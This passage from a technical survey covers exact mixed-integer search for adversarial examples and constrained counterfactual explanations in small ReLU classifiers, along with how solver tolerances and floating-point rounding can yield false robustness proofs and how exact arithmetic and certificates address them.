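The excess is larger after adversarial training for all six designs. Carlini and colleagues saw no such difference, but they compared only 35 searches. On this evidence, the miss rates of Tjeng and colleagues are probably too high for networks with ordinary training. They are less misleading for robustly trained networks, which are usually what people who test robustness are interested in.

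The effect of network size is harder to test. The largest digit classifier in UG100 has the smallest excess, but all of UG100's networks are tiny. For larger networks, a stronger attack can at least establish a minimum number of misses. Wang and colleagues tested their bound-guided attack on three adversarially trained digit classifiers with ε = 0.3.

| Hidden units | PGD success rate | Bound-guided success rate | Share of the second attack's successes that PGD missed |
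|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 39.2% | 56.2% | At least 30% |
| 10,240 | 34.4% | 44.4% | At least 23% |
| 38,656 | 7.2% | 11.6% | At least 38% |

Both attacks had the same amount of time on the first two networks. These minimums are higher than the 21% that PGD missed at the same ε in the exact comparison, so large misses also occur on networks that a solver cannot handle. The third network is the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues. On it, 20 runs of PGD with 100 steps each raised the adversarial error found to 10.7%, so more restarts would have closed most of the difference there.

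Strong attacks miss fewer adversarial examples, but they still miss some. On larger classifiers, BaB-Attack found 88 adversarial examples that AutoAttack and PGD with 500 restarts had missed.

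## Counterfactual explanations under real-world constraints

When a search misses a counterfactual, a rejected loan applicant may get no advice, or advice to make a bigger change than necessary. A missed adversarial example instead makes the classifier look safer than it is. As in a targeted adversarial search, the program looks for the nearest input that gets a chosen label, here "approved". But it must also consider only changes the applicant can make, and this requirement adds most of the new difficulty.

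### What a counterfactual is for

Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, lists three uses for a counterfactual: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what would change it. An attacker instead wants the classifier to be wrong, so an altered picture of a 3 must still look like a 3, but any pixel may change. A lender, by contrast, wants approved applicants to repay, and applicants cannot get younger or erase a missed payment. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, conclude that attack methods do not carry over directly, although the two problems look similar.

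The right constraints depend on what the explanation is for. A search should hold race fixed when the aim is to advise someone what to do next, but let it vary when checking whether a decision was fair. Russell trained a linear model to predict whether law students would get above-average grades in their first year. For one student whom the model rated above average, the search listed three changes that would each have reversed the prediction: an admission test score of 33.9 instead of 39.0, a grade average of 2.5 instead of 3.1, or being black. The third is useless as advice but is strong evidence of discrimination. A search that held race fixed would have missed this evidence.

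### From linear models to neural networks

An earlier method by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Russell used gradient descent to minimise the distance plus a penalty, λ·(f(x′) − c)², where f is the model's output and c the wanted value. Enforcing the wanted output takes a large λ, which turns the objective into a deep, narrow valley that is hard to descend. The method could also return nonsense, such as −0.7 for a race variable that must be 0 or 1. Running it once for each valid setting would avoid this, but would take about four million runs on one credit dataset.

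Russell's integer program states the requirements as constraints instead. A linear model's decision is a single linear inequality, so the program needs 0-1 variables only to describe the applicant's data. Berk Ustun and colleagues independently proposed integer programs for linear models in the same year. *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Röber and Birbil, 2022) credits Ustun's group with introducing the distinction between features that can change, features that can change only under some conditions, and features that cannot change.

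Mohammadi and colleagues extended this approach to neural networks by adding the ReLU encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. Their program has one set of 0-1 variables for the data and another for whether each unstable ReLU is active. A ReLU is unstable if the bounds on its input allow it to be either active or inactive. Fixing a feature, or allowing it to change in only one direction, narrows the range of inputs and tightens these bounds, which can reduce the number of ReLUs that need a 0-1 variable.

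### Writing the constraints

Most of the requirements that come up in practice take one or two lines.

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Feature j cannot change | x′ⱼ = xⱼ |
| Feature j can only rise | x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ |
| Feature j is a whole number | x′ⱼ is an integer variable |
| One of m categories | f₁ + … + fₘ = 1, each f is 0 or 1 |
| One of m ordered levels | f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ fₘ, each f is 0 or 1 |
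| Only the changes c₁, …, cₘ | x′ⱼ = xⱼ + c₁·p₁ + … + cₘ·pₘ, the p add up to 1, each p is 0 or 1 |
| At most K features change | −M·sⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ M·sⱼ, the s add up to at most K, each s is 0 or 1 |

With ordered levels, the third of five education levels is encoded as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the constraint rules out patterns such as 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Moving up two levels then counts as twice the change of moving up one, which a plain list of categories cannot express. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite list of allowed changes for every feature. In the last row, M is the largest change the program allows, and sⱼ must be 1 if feature j changes.

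Some features mix numbers and codes. In the credit data Russell used, the months since the last missed payment can be an ordinary number, or −7, −8 or −9 for various kinds of missing or inapplicable record. Going from 7 months to 8 is a small change, but going from code −7 to code −8 is a change of a different kind. Russell gives each code its own 0-1 variable d and adds a variable a for "ordinary number":

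d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + a = 1

L·a + F·(1 − a) ≤ c ≤ U·a + F·(1 − a)

If a = 1, c can take any value between L and U. If a = 0, exactly one code applies and c stays at a fixed value F. Every solution is then a possible record, though not always one the applicant can reach. For example, one applicant had missed a payment three months earlier, but the first suggestion included the code for no missed payments. Excluding such a suggestion requires an additional constraint.

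The program also needs a distance that can compare changes in income with changes in housing. Mohammadi and colleagues divide each numerical change by the feature's full range, count any change of category as 1, and average over the features. A change of category therefore counts as much as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. Russell divides by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ. That measure is always zero for a 0-1 feature, so Russell uses a multiple of the standard deviation there. Changing these weights can change which counterfactual is nearest, and the solver's proof of optimality does not show which weights are right.

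Since the lender cannot know which changes each applicant would find easy, several different answers are more useful than one. Russell solves the program, forbids one of the changes in the answer, and solves it again. If forbidding a change leaves no solution, the search drops that constraint. Mohammadi and colleagues instead require each new answer to be at least a distance δ from every earlier one, which makes each solve slower than the last. Maragno and colleagues avoid the extra solves by keeping the incumbents that the solver finds on its way to the optimum. This needs almost no extra computation, but they acknowledge that it gives no control over how different the answers are.

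### The small network with constraints

In the small network, A = 1, B = 4·h1 with h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the original input is x = 0. Suppose we want the label B. Without further constraints, the nearest counterfactual is x = 0.75, if we count a tie between A and B as a success.

Suppose first that x may only fall, so it lies between −1 and 0. The sum entering h1 is then at most −0.5. Interval arithmetic shows that h1 is always off and that B is always 0, while A is 1. The program has no solution, and the solver proves this without branching. A gradient search would also find nothing, but the applicant couldn't tell from that whether an answer existed.

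Now suppose that x can increase or decrease, but only in steps of 0.5. The program includes the constraint x = 0.5·k, where k is a whole number from −2 to 2.

1. As before, only the branch with h1 on can contain a solution. Its nearest point is x = 0.75, which makes k = 1.5.
2. The solver branches on k. If k ≤ 1, x is at most 0.5 and B is 0, so this part contains no solution.
3. If k ≥ 2, the nearest point is x = 1, where B = 2.

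The nearest counterfactual is therefore x = 1. Solving without the step constraint and then rounding is unreliable, because the unconstrained answer, 0.75, is halfway between 0.5, which fails, and 1, which works. With many features, every rounding of the unconstrained answer may fail.

### MIP-OBJ and MIP-EXP

Mohammadi and colleagues search for the nearest counterfactual in two ways. MIP-OBJ makes the distance the objective and solves one program, with ReLU bounds that cover the whole input range. MIP-EXP solves a series of smaller programs:

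1. It looks for a counterfactual at a distance between 0 and a small number ε.
2. If there is none, it tries distances from ε to 2ε, then from 2ε to 4ε, and so on.
3. Once it finds a counterfactual, it repeatedly halves that last interval to locate the nearest one.

Within each interval, MIP-EXP computes new bounds, optimises the network's output, and stops as soon as the decision changes. In the small network with ε = 0.1, h1 is always off in the first three intervals, which reach to 0.4, so bounds alone rule them out. The fourth interval, from 0.4 to 0.8, contains the answer.

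The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 10 units and 500 people from each of three datasets: Adult (predicting income), COMPAS (predicting reoffending) and Credit. Both methods were much faster than MACE, an earlier method that uses an SMT solver. They also handled the l2 norm on Adult and Credit, which MACE could not. MIP-OBJ was faster than DiCE, a gradient method, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs. It found a counterfactual for everyone, while DiCE failed for two of the 500 people in Adult.

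Mohammadi and colleagues found a weakness when they tested networks with more layers and measured coverage, the share of people for whom a method returned a valid answer.

| Dataset | MIP-OBJ | MIP-EXP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| COMPAS | 99.1% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Credit | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |

In theory, the two MIP methods always reach 100% coverage. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the failures on COMPAS to numerical instability in the solver. Coverage was better when they widened the layers instead, and only DiCE on Adult fell short of 100%, at 99.1%. But DiCE was faster than the MIP methods on the larger networks for Adult and Credit.

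In 2026, Pal and colleagues did not reproduce the exact methods' speed advantage over DiCE, even on small networks. On Adult, using networks with two layers of 64 units, the median time was 0.0007 seconds for DiCE, 1.5 seconds for MIP-OBJ and 3.8 seconds for MIP-EXP. They had rewritten DiCE themselves, so its original code may explain much of the earlier result. DiCE's counterfactuals were still worse, with a median l1 distance of 0.475, against 0.237 for the exact methods.

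Neither MIP method is better in every case. On Adult, with four-layer networks and a 60-second limit, MIP-OBJ nearly always returned a counterfactual, but its median distance was 8.0, compared with 0.384 for MIP-EXP. On another dataset, also with four-layer networks, MIP-OBJ found a counterfactual for every person and MIP-EXP for only 29%. With eight layers, MIP-OBJ found almost no counterfactuals on any dataset. Even an unfinished MIP-EXP run proves that the intervals it has already searched contain no counterfactual.

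### DASH

DASH, which Pal and colleagues published in October 2026, gives up the proof and concentrates on finding close, valid answers quickly. It works in up to ten rounds:

1. It changes one feature at a time, by several different amounts. It also tries the ends of each feature's allowed range and every other permitted category.
2. It computes gradients at up to 16 of the most promising inputs so far and steps along them, which changes several features at once. It also uses each gradient to estimate where a line from the original input would meet the decision boundary, and tries points around there.
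3. It moves any value outside its limits back to the nearest allowed value.
4. It keeps the nearest input with the wanted label and carries up to 16 promising failures into the next round.

At the end, it moves the best answer back towards the original for as long as the decision holds, leaving the categories alone.

The step sizes in the first stage come from the network's weights. Multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from a feature to the output, then adding up the products, gives a limit on how fast the output can change. In the small network, B can rise by at most 4 for each unit of x. B starts 1 below A, so x must move by at least 0.25. DASH tries 1, 2, 4 and more times this amount, and four times 0.25 takes it to x = 1, where B exceeds A. Moving back towards 0 then gives 0.75, to within a small safety margin. Gradient ascent from x = 0 would never leave the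 flat region. If x may only fall, however, DASH returns no counterfactual and does not prove that none exists. It also has no constraint for fixed steps, so it would return 0.75 even when x must move by 0.5 at a time.

Pal and colleagues tested it on Adult, COMPAS and two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. For each dataset, they trained three networks at each depth of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, with 64 units per layer. They searched for counterfactuals for 50 people per network in each of three norms, for a total of 9,000 cases. They ran the exact methods only on the 5,400 cases from the three shallowest depths, with 60 seconds and four processor threads for each. At least one exact method proved the optimum in 3,448 of these cases, or 64%. The l1 results show that exact search quickly becomes ineffective as networks get deeper.

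| Layers | MIP-EXP: valid answer | MIP-EXP: proved nearest | MIP-EXP: median seconds | DASH: valid answer | DASH: median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2.0 | 99.7% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 (limit) | 99.5% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 (limit) | 99.2% | 0.07 |

DASH returned a valid answer in all 3,448 cases with a proven optimum. The answer's distance was within 1% of the optimum in 82.7% of these cases and within 5% in about 95%.

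These cases are easier than average. With eight layers and the l1 norm, MIP-EXP found an answer for 87% of the people in Give Me Some Credit, which has ten inputs, but for only 2% of those in Adult, which has 108 after encoding. DASH could be less accurate on the cases that no solver finished. One reason to suspect this is that it was least accurate on HELOC, where the solvers proved the fewest optima. Even there, 96% of its l1 answers were within 5% of a proven optimum.

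Only the exact methods could show that some people have no counterfactual, meaning that no permitted change would have altered the decision. MIP-EXP proved this for four combinations of person and network, three of them in the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The constraints for that dataset fix a person's age, late payments and number of dependants, and allow income only to rise and debt only to fall. Such a proof could matter a great deal to someone about to spend a year paying off debts, but it depends on the constraints the researchers chose. DASH returned no valid counterfactual in about 50 of the 9,000 cases. These include the four impossible combinations, each counted once per norm, and for most of the others nobody knows whether a counterfactual exists.

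### Attack methods on tabular data

Pal and colleagues also compared DASH with nine other fast methods. The table covers seven of them and pools all 9,000 cases. Distances are relative to the closest valid answer that any of the ten methods found, which may not be the true optimum.

| Method | Received the limits on each feature | Valid | Valid and within 5% of closest | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
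| DASH | Yes | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.061 |
| NICE | Yes | 98.9% | 14.6% | 0.023 |
| DiCE | Yes | 94.5% | 8.0% | 0.001 |
| PGD with bisection | Yes | 93.6% | 41.1% | 0.298 |
| Wachter's method | Yes | 93.0% | 37.5% | 1.583 |
| FMN | Yes | 45.9% | 30.7% | 0.156 |
| FAB | No | 33.1% | 32.1% | 0.014 |
| DeepFool | No | 10.8% | 5.2% | Under 0.001 |

NICE copies values from the nearest training example that has the desired label. PGD, FMN, FAB and DeepFool are adversarial attacks. FAB and DeepFool nearly always changed the decision, but mostly by violating the constraints. FMN more often found no counterfactual. PGD, with an outer search for the smallest distance, usually satisfied the constraints, but its counterfactuals were often much farther from the input than the closest one.

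FAB and DeepFool violated the constraints because they were run without them, not because attacks cannot handle constraints. FAB already keeps every feature within a range, and requiring a feature to stay fixed or move in only one direction just narrows that range. Give Me Some Credit has no categorical features, so giving FAB these ranges would have prevented all its violations there. FAB's valid answers were nearly always among the closest. A version of FAB that also handled categorical features might therefore compete with DASH, but Pal and colleagues did not test one.

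On images, the attacks did better than DASH. Pal and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would turn a 3 into an 8, constraining only the range of each pixel. FAB came within 5% of the closest known answer in at least 97% of cases in every norm, while DASH did so in 45% to 61%. DASH's advantage elsewhere therefore seems to come from data with categories and a few very important features, rather than from a generally better search.

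### When the nearest answer is implausible

The nearest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, possibly in a region where the network has seen no data. There, it may resemble an adversarial example more than useful advice. Maragno and colleagues show this problem on a German credit dataset. Their first program required only a small distance, the desired label and valid categories, and it produced a counterfactual with a negative loan amount. After they added limits on what could change, one counterfactual changed only the applicant's age.

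Their remedy is to require the answer to be a weighted average of past cases with the wanted label:

x′ = λ₁·x₁ + … + λₙ·xₙ, where the λ are at least 0 and add up to 1

This adds one continuous variable for each past case and no 0-1 variables. If all past cases with label B in the small network lay between 0.9 and 1, the nearest permitted answer would be 0.9 instead of 0.75. On the German data, the answers became more realistic but changed more features. An average of cases from two very different groups can still resemble no real person, so Maragno and colleagues suggest averaging only within each cluster of cases. They also warn that the combined constraints may leave no solution. If so, this constraint can be loosened to allow answers within a small distance of such an average.

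Kanamori and colleagues had earlier put plausibility into the objective. They describe their method, DACE, as using a distance measure that accounts for correlations between features, so a change that goes against the usual pattern receives a larger penalty.

Their ordered counterfactuals account for the fact that changing one feature often changes another. In their loan example, an ordinary search suggests raising income by 5. The ordered version suggests first improving job skills by 1 and then raising income by 6, an increase that the skill improvement itself produces. On a real credit dataset and a network with 200 hidden units, optimising the changes and their order together gave an average cost of 1.57, compared with 3.35 for choosing the changes first and ordering them afterwards. But allowing K steps makes the program about K times as large, and the effects of one feature on another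 are estimates that assume linear relationships.

### Conformal constraints

CONFEX, by Bilkhoo and colleagues, aims to keep counterfactuals out of regions where the network's predictions are unreliable. Its simplest version uses held-out examples to set a single required margin. The statistical guarantee behind that margin holds on average for new cases that resemble the held-out ones, but a solver picks the nearest point that meets the margin rather than a typical case. That point may lie where there is no data, because networks can be very confident there.

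Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore calculate the margin from held-out examples near the candidate answer. Doing this directly takes a lot of computation because the solver has not yet found the answer. The program needs two 0-1 variables for every held-out example, one for whether it is close enough to count and one for its position in the ranking of scores. With 10,000 examples, this adds 20,000 variables, so they did not test this version extensively.

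Their practical version, CONFEX-Tree, does this work in advance:

1. It splits the held-out examples by category, then repeatedly cuts each group in half along its widest feature, until no feature varies by more than a chosen width h.
2. It calculates a separate margin for each of the resulting small groups.
3. The program selects the group that the candidate answer belongs to and applies its margin. It rejects a candidate that differs from the centre of its group by more than h/2 in any feature.

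The table compares this with the plain nearest counterfactual for neural networks on two datasets. Plausibility measures how well a counterfactual fits in with real examples of the wanted label, with a maximum score of 1. Sensitivity measures how much the counterfactual changes when the original data change slightly.

| Dataset | Method | Distance | Plausibility | Sensitivity (tenths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
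| California housing | Nearest counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.38 | 41.83 |
| California housing | Single margin | 0.03 | 0.36 | 15.70 |
| California housing | CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| German credit | Nearest counterfactual | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| German credit | Single margin | 1.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| German credit | CONFEX-Tree | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The single margin did not make the answers more plausible, and on the German data it made them less plausible. CONFEX-Tree improved both measures, but its answers required a change about ten times as large on the housing data and 1.5 times as large on the German data. The table somewhat favours CONFEX-Tree because Bilkhoo and colleagues report its results at the width h that gave the most plausible answers.

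Requiring more certainty can also rule out every possible answer. With required coverage of 99% and a small h, no test example qualified.

Even the local guarantee holds only on average over each small group, while the solver chooses a single point from that group. The guarantee also describes people who already have such data. Someone who pays off a debt to get approved may repay less reliably than someone who never had the debt, and no margin calculated from past cases can rule that out.

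### When the lender retrains the network

An applicant may need months to follow the advice, and the lender may retrain the network in the meantime. Mohammadi and colleagues note that work on counterfactuals commonly assumes a fixed model. If the model changes even slightly, the nearest counterfactual can stop working. In the small network, if retraining lowers B's weight from 4 to 3.8, B is only 0.95 at x = 0.75, and an applicant who followed the advice exactly gets label A.

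Requiring a margin of 0.2 helps because the original program then returns x = 0.8, where the retrained network gives B = 1.14. But this margin is a guess about how much the network will change. If the weight fell to 3.2, B would be 0.96 and the applicant would again fail.

A robust formulation includes the range of expected changes. Suppose B's weight could end up between 3.2 and 4.8. Since h1 is never negative, the lowest weight is always the worst case, so the program needs only the constraint 3.2·h1 ≥ 1. The nearest answer becomes x = 0.8125. This method works for the output weights of any ReLU network and needs no extra switches. However, retraining also changes the earlier layers, where an uncertain weight multiplies a quantity that depends on other uncertain weights, so the worst case is no longer linear.

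A lender could instead train several networks and require all of them to approve the counterfactual. The program must contain every network, so five networks need roughly five times as many binary variables as one, and solving time can grow much faster. The proof covers only those five networks, not any the lender trains later.

Plausibility constraints may help here too, because networks trained on similar data probably disagree least where there are many examples with the same label. This is still a conjecture for the methods above. CONFEX's sensitivity scores concern changes in the applicant's data, not in the network, and Maragno and colleagues leave robustness to later work. The simplest protection may be for the lender to promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, whatever the new network predicts.

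## Whether the solver's answer holds for the network that runs

The solver and the deployed network do slightly different calculations, even with the same weights. The solver accepts small violations of its constraints, and the network rounds after nearly every addition and multiplication. Many image files also store each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels, so saving the solver's input as an image may change it slightly. These differences are usually tiny, but the nearest adversarial example or counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, where a tiny difference can change the label.

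### Solver tolerances

According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default counts a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 10⁻⁶, and a variable as an integer if its value is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. The solver needs some tolerance because its own arithmetic also rounds.

An error of 10⁻⁵ in a switch can have a large effect because the encoding multiplies the switch by a bound. Suppose someone encodes h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5) in the small network with bounds of −10⁶ and 10⁶:

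h1 ≤ 10⁶·a

h1 ≤ x − 0.5 + 10⁶·(1 − a)

At x = 0 the unit is off, so h1 should be 0. But the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, and the first constraint then allows h1 = 10, while the second allows far more. B can therefore reach 40 while A is 1, so the solver may report that the network mislabels the original input.

The same error allows h1 = 0.01 and B = 0.04 with an upper bound of 1,000, but only h1 = 0.000005 and B = 0.00002 with the correct bound of 0.5. Tight bounds therefore make the search more accurate as well as faster.

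Reducing the tolerance is a weaker remedy. According to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, the lowest setting is 10⁻⁹, and very low settings can make the solver much slower. Even at 10⁻⁹, a bound of 10⁶ still allows h1 = 0.001. AIMMS's *Integrality*, a help page for modelling software that uses Gurobi, warns that too low a setting can make Gurobi wrongly report that a problem has no solution. In a search for adversarial examples, that result would look like a proof of robustness.

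Tolerances on constraints and switches only add solutions, so on their own they can produce false adversarial examples but not false proofs. False proofs come from rounding in the solver's calculations. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) gives an example from a standard benchmark. Gurobi and SCIP both declared a set of 118 conditions infeasible, even with some slack allowed in each condition, but exact arithmetic produced a solution. Some of its values were around 10²⁴, which was possible because 66 of the variables had no finite bound. A network encoding with finite bounds excludes such values, but agreement between two solvers still doesn't guarantee that their answer is correct.

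### Rounding inside the network

Gurobi uses double-precision floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. Networks often run in single precision, which keeps about seven. Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the terms. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰, while cancelling the two 10²⁰ terms first gives 2020.

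A hidden unit may add up hundreds of products in an order the software chooses for speed, and the order affects the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing convolutional layers in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, and found that their rounding errors differed. The same weights can therefore give different labels on different machines if the input is close enough to the decision boundary.

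### Checking a found input

Anyone can check an adversarial example that a solver returns:

1. Convert it to the format that the network receives.
2. Confirm that it is still in the perturbation set.
3. Run the deployed network on it, with the same software and hardware, and look at the label.

If the label is wrong, the adversarial example is genuine, however inaccurate the solver was. The check takes one forward pass.

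If the label is right, the case is undecided. One way to continue is to fix every switch at exactly 0 or 1 and solve the remaining linear program again. In the example above, setting a = 0 forces h1 to within 10⁻⁶ of 0, which shows that the solver's solution was false.

A forward pass tests only one image, so it cannot confirm that no adversarial example exists. In a 28-by-28 image with 256 brightness levels, a change of up to 0.1 leaves at least 26 allowed values for every pixel, so the perturbation set contains at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 1,100 digits. Running PGD on the deployed network can still show that a proof is false by finding an adversarial example.

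### Rounding a solution to 8 bits

An 8-bit image stores each pixel as k/255, where k is a whole number from 0 to 255. A solver that treats pixels as real numbers will usually return values between these levels.

In the small network, the nearest solution is x = 0.75, where A and B tie. This corresponds to k = 191.25. Rounding to k = 191 gives x = 0.7490 and B = 0.996, so the label goes back to A. The nearest 8-bit value that gives label B is k = 192, where x = 0.7529 and B = 1.012.

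A least-distance solution has no margin to spare, so if rounding errors are equally likely to raise or lower the margin, rounding will undo the change of label about half the time. Rounding moves each pixel by at most 1/510. If the margin changes by 0.1 per unit of each of 784 pixels, rounding can lower it by at most 0.154, so requiring a margin of 0.154 would guarantee that the new label survives, provided the activation pattern stays the same. With this many pixels the errors mostly cancel, and a typical change is about 0.003, so a margin of 0.01 would nearly always be enough.

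Rounding can also push an input out of the perturbation set. A limit of 0.1 is 25.5 brightness levels, so a pixel changed by the full amount may round to a change of 26 levels, or 0.102. Rounding towards the original pixel avoids this but shrinks the change, which may restore the correct label.

As with other features that change only in fixed steps, the program can restrict each pixel to its allowed levels by setting x′ⱼ = kⱼ/255, where kⱼ is an integer variable. This adds 784 integer variables for a digit image and can slow the search considerably. Restricting the inputs to a finite set also doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty, because Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness proof covers inputs of fixed precision, including most image encodings.

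A proof for real-valued pixels also covers 8-bit images, since these are a subset of the real-valued ones, but the reverse is not true. For example, if x may rise only to 0.7505, the small network has real-valued adversarial examples just above 0.75 but no 8-bit ones.

### How often proofs fail

Jia and Rinard looked for images that MIPVerify had proved robust but for which the real network still had an adversarial example. They took 32 digits and 32 colour photographs and dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded. They then made tiny random changes to the input that came closest to being misclassified. Across the five implementations, this produced adversarial examples in 16 of 160 cases for digits and 66 of 160 for photographs. The convolution algorithm with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of these 82 cases.

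CROWN, which uses looser bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the dimmed ones. The looser bounds happened to leave a safety margin. Complete search lacks this margin, so it is more vulnerable to rounding errors.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) tested a MIP verifier on a digit classifier with ordinary training. They found adversarial examples for 9,671 unaltered test images, then used the verifier to check whether the network was robust up to the exact distance between each image and its adversarial example. The verifier should have answered no every time, but it reported that the network was robust for 1,531 images (15.8%). Rounding in the distance calculation may explain some of these errors. For linear digit classifiers, the attack's highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16% when Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper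 limit on the distance, but they did not repeat that test on neural networks.

Both studies deliberately tested borderline cases, so their percentages overstate how often proofs fail at a fixed ε. A false proof requires the largest margin to be within rounding error of zero. In the hardest case where Jia and Rinard's search succeeded, that margin was 0.00032 from zero. If 10,000 images had largest margins spread evenly between −5 and 5, about one would be within 0.0005 of zero.

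*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier on 8-bit images at the usual values of ε. The certifier bounds how fast the true label's lead over the other labels can change, and certifies an image if that lead is too large to disappear within ε. On three naturally trained networks, PGD found no adversarial example for any certified image. This is reassuring, but PGD may have missed some, and this kind of certifier has more room for error than a MIP solver.

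The danger is much greater when someone builds a network to mislead the verifier. Zombori and colleagues designed networks in which very large numbers cancel and the solver's rounding erases a small but decisive term. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK for all 8,500 settings of the simplest design. They then added hidden behaviour to one of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, so that brightening a single pixel changes the label. MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the original network, although the true figure was 100%.

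Murray produced a similar effect by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The accuracy of one altered digit classifier fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For a classifier of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. An ordinary solver's proof is therefore reasonable evidence about a network only if its developer is trusted.

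Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This did not affect the original classifier's accuracy or adversarial error. In the altered network, it disabled the hidden behaviour about half the time. Otherwise the behaviour still worked, but MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. They offer this as a defence only against their own attack and expect that others are possible.

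### Safety margins and outward rounding

An easy precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example by using ε = 0.101 when 0.1 is enough, or by requiring the largest margin to stay below −κ instead of 0. Some borderline images can then no longer be proven safe. It is hard to know how much room to leave. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed safe distance was wrong by more than 0.1, and Jia and Rinard note that an adversary can rescale the logits. A fixed κ is sensible for ordinary networks, but it gives a guarantee only if it exceeds a proven bound on all the rounding errors.

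*Outward rounding* can provide such a limit. It replaces each number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the true value of 1. When Jin and colleagues applied this method to random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell from about 50% to zero.

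For a MIP verifier, the ReLU bounds l and u and the solver's own bounds would all need this treatment. The intervals must also contain every result the deployed network could produce. Jia and Rinard point out that this ties the proof to a particular implementation, so switching to a faster convolution algorithm or lower-precision hardware can invalidate it.

Most current verifiers do not account for floating-point rounding. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes a significant gap between these tools' theoretical guarantees and what their floating-point implementations deliver. Murray knew of only one other public verifier, ERAN, that accounts for rounding in networks of the size tested. In single precision, ERAN's GPU version allowed so much for rounding that it lost most of its certificates on most of the networks.

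Murray's certifier calculates the rounding allowance separately, for the whole perturbation set, and adds it to the required lead for the true label. It takes milliseconds per input on a CPU and loses few certificates, except on the colour-photograph classifier, where extra measurements in double precision recovered most of the lost ones. Unlike a complete search, it cannot decide close cases, but a similar calculation could supply the κ for an integer program.

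### Exact arithmetic and proof certificates

SCIP 10, released in November 2025, has an exact mode that can solve mixed-integer linear programs without tolerances. It uses floating-point arithmetic with safe rounding where possible and fractions of whole numbers where necessary (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). On a general benchmark with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 problem runs, compared with 342 for the default mode. The exact mode was three to four times slower than ordinary SCIP with the same features, and about ten times slower than the default version.

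The exact mode can also write a certificate, which another program can check without repeating the search. The certificate combines inequalities, rounds bounds on whole-number expressions and splits the problem into cases. In the small network, a certificate that B cannot reach A when x is at most 0.7 would look roughly like this:

1. Assume a = 0. Four times the constraint h1 ≤ 0.5·a gives B ≤ 0, which contradicts B ≥ 1.
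2. Assume a = 1. Four times the constraint h1 ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5·(1 − a) gives B ≤ 4·0.7 − 2 = 0.8, which also contradicts B ≥ 1.
3. Since a must be 0 or 1, there is no solution.

A checker only has to confirm the arithmetic. One available checker is formally verified, meaning that a computer-checked proof shows it is correct. Certificates therefore let people check a claim that no adversarial example exists, although the certificate file may be enormous for a hard problem. Hojny and colleagues report that writing and checking a certificate adds no more time than the solving itself takes. Cutting planes leave the file incomplete by default, but a script named in SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode* fills in the missing steps.

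The certificate covers the program only after SCIP has simplified it. A separate certificate for the simplification is available only for problems with 0-1 variables and whole-number data, which excludes the usual network encoding. The certificate also assumes the ReLU bounds l and u are correct. If rounding made either bound slightly too tight, the network could still be vulnerable despite a valid certificate.

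Jia and Rinard note that even a perfect certificate describes a network that calculates exactly, while the deployed network rounds. A network that uses only whole-number arithmetic avoids this mismatch. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, encodes such networks bit by bit, so the mixed-integer program describes the calculation the processor performs. An ordinary solver still applies its own tolerances to that program, so a full guarantee would also need an exact solver.

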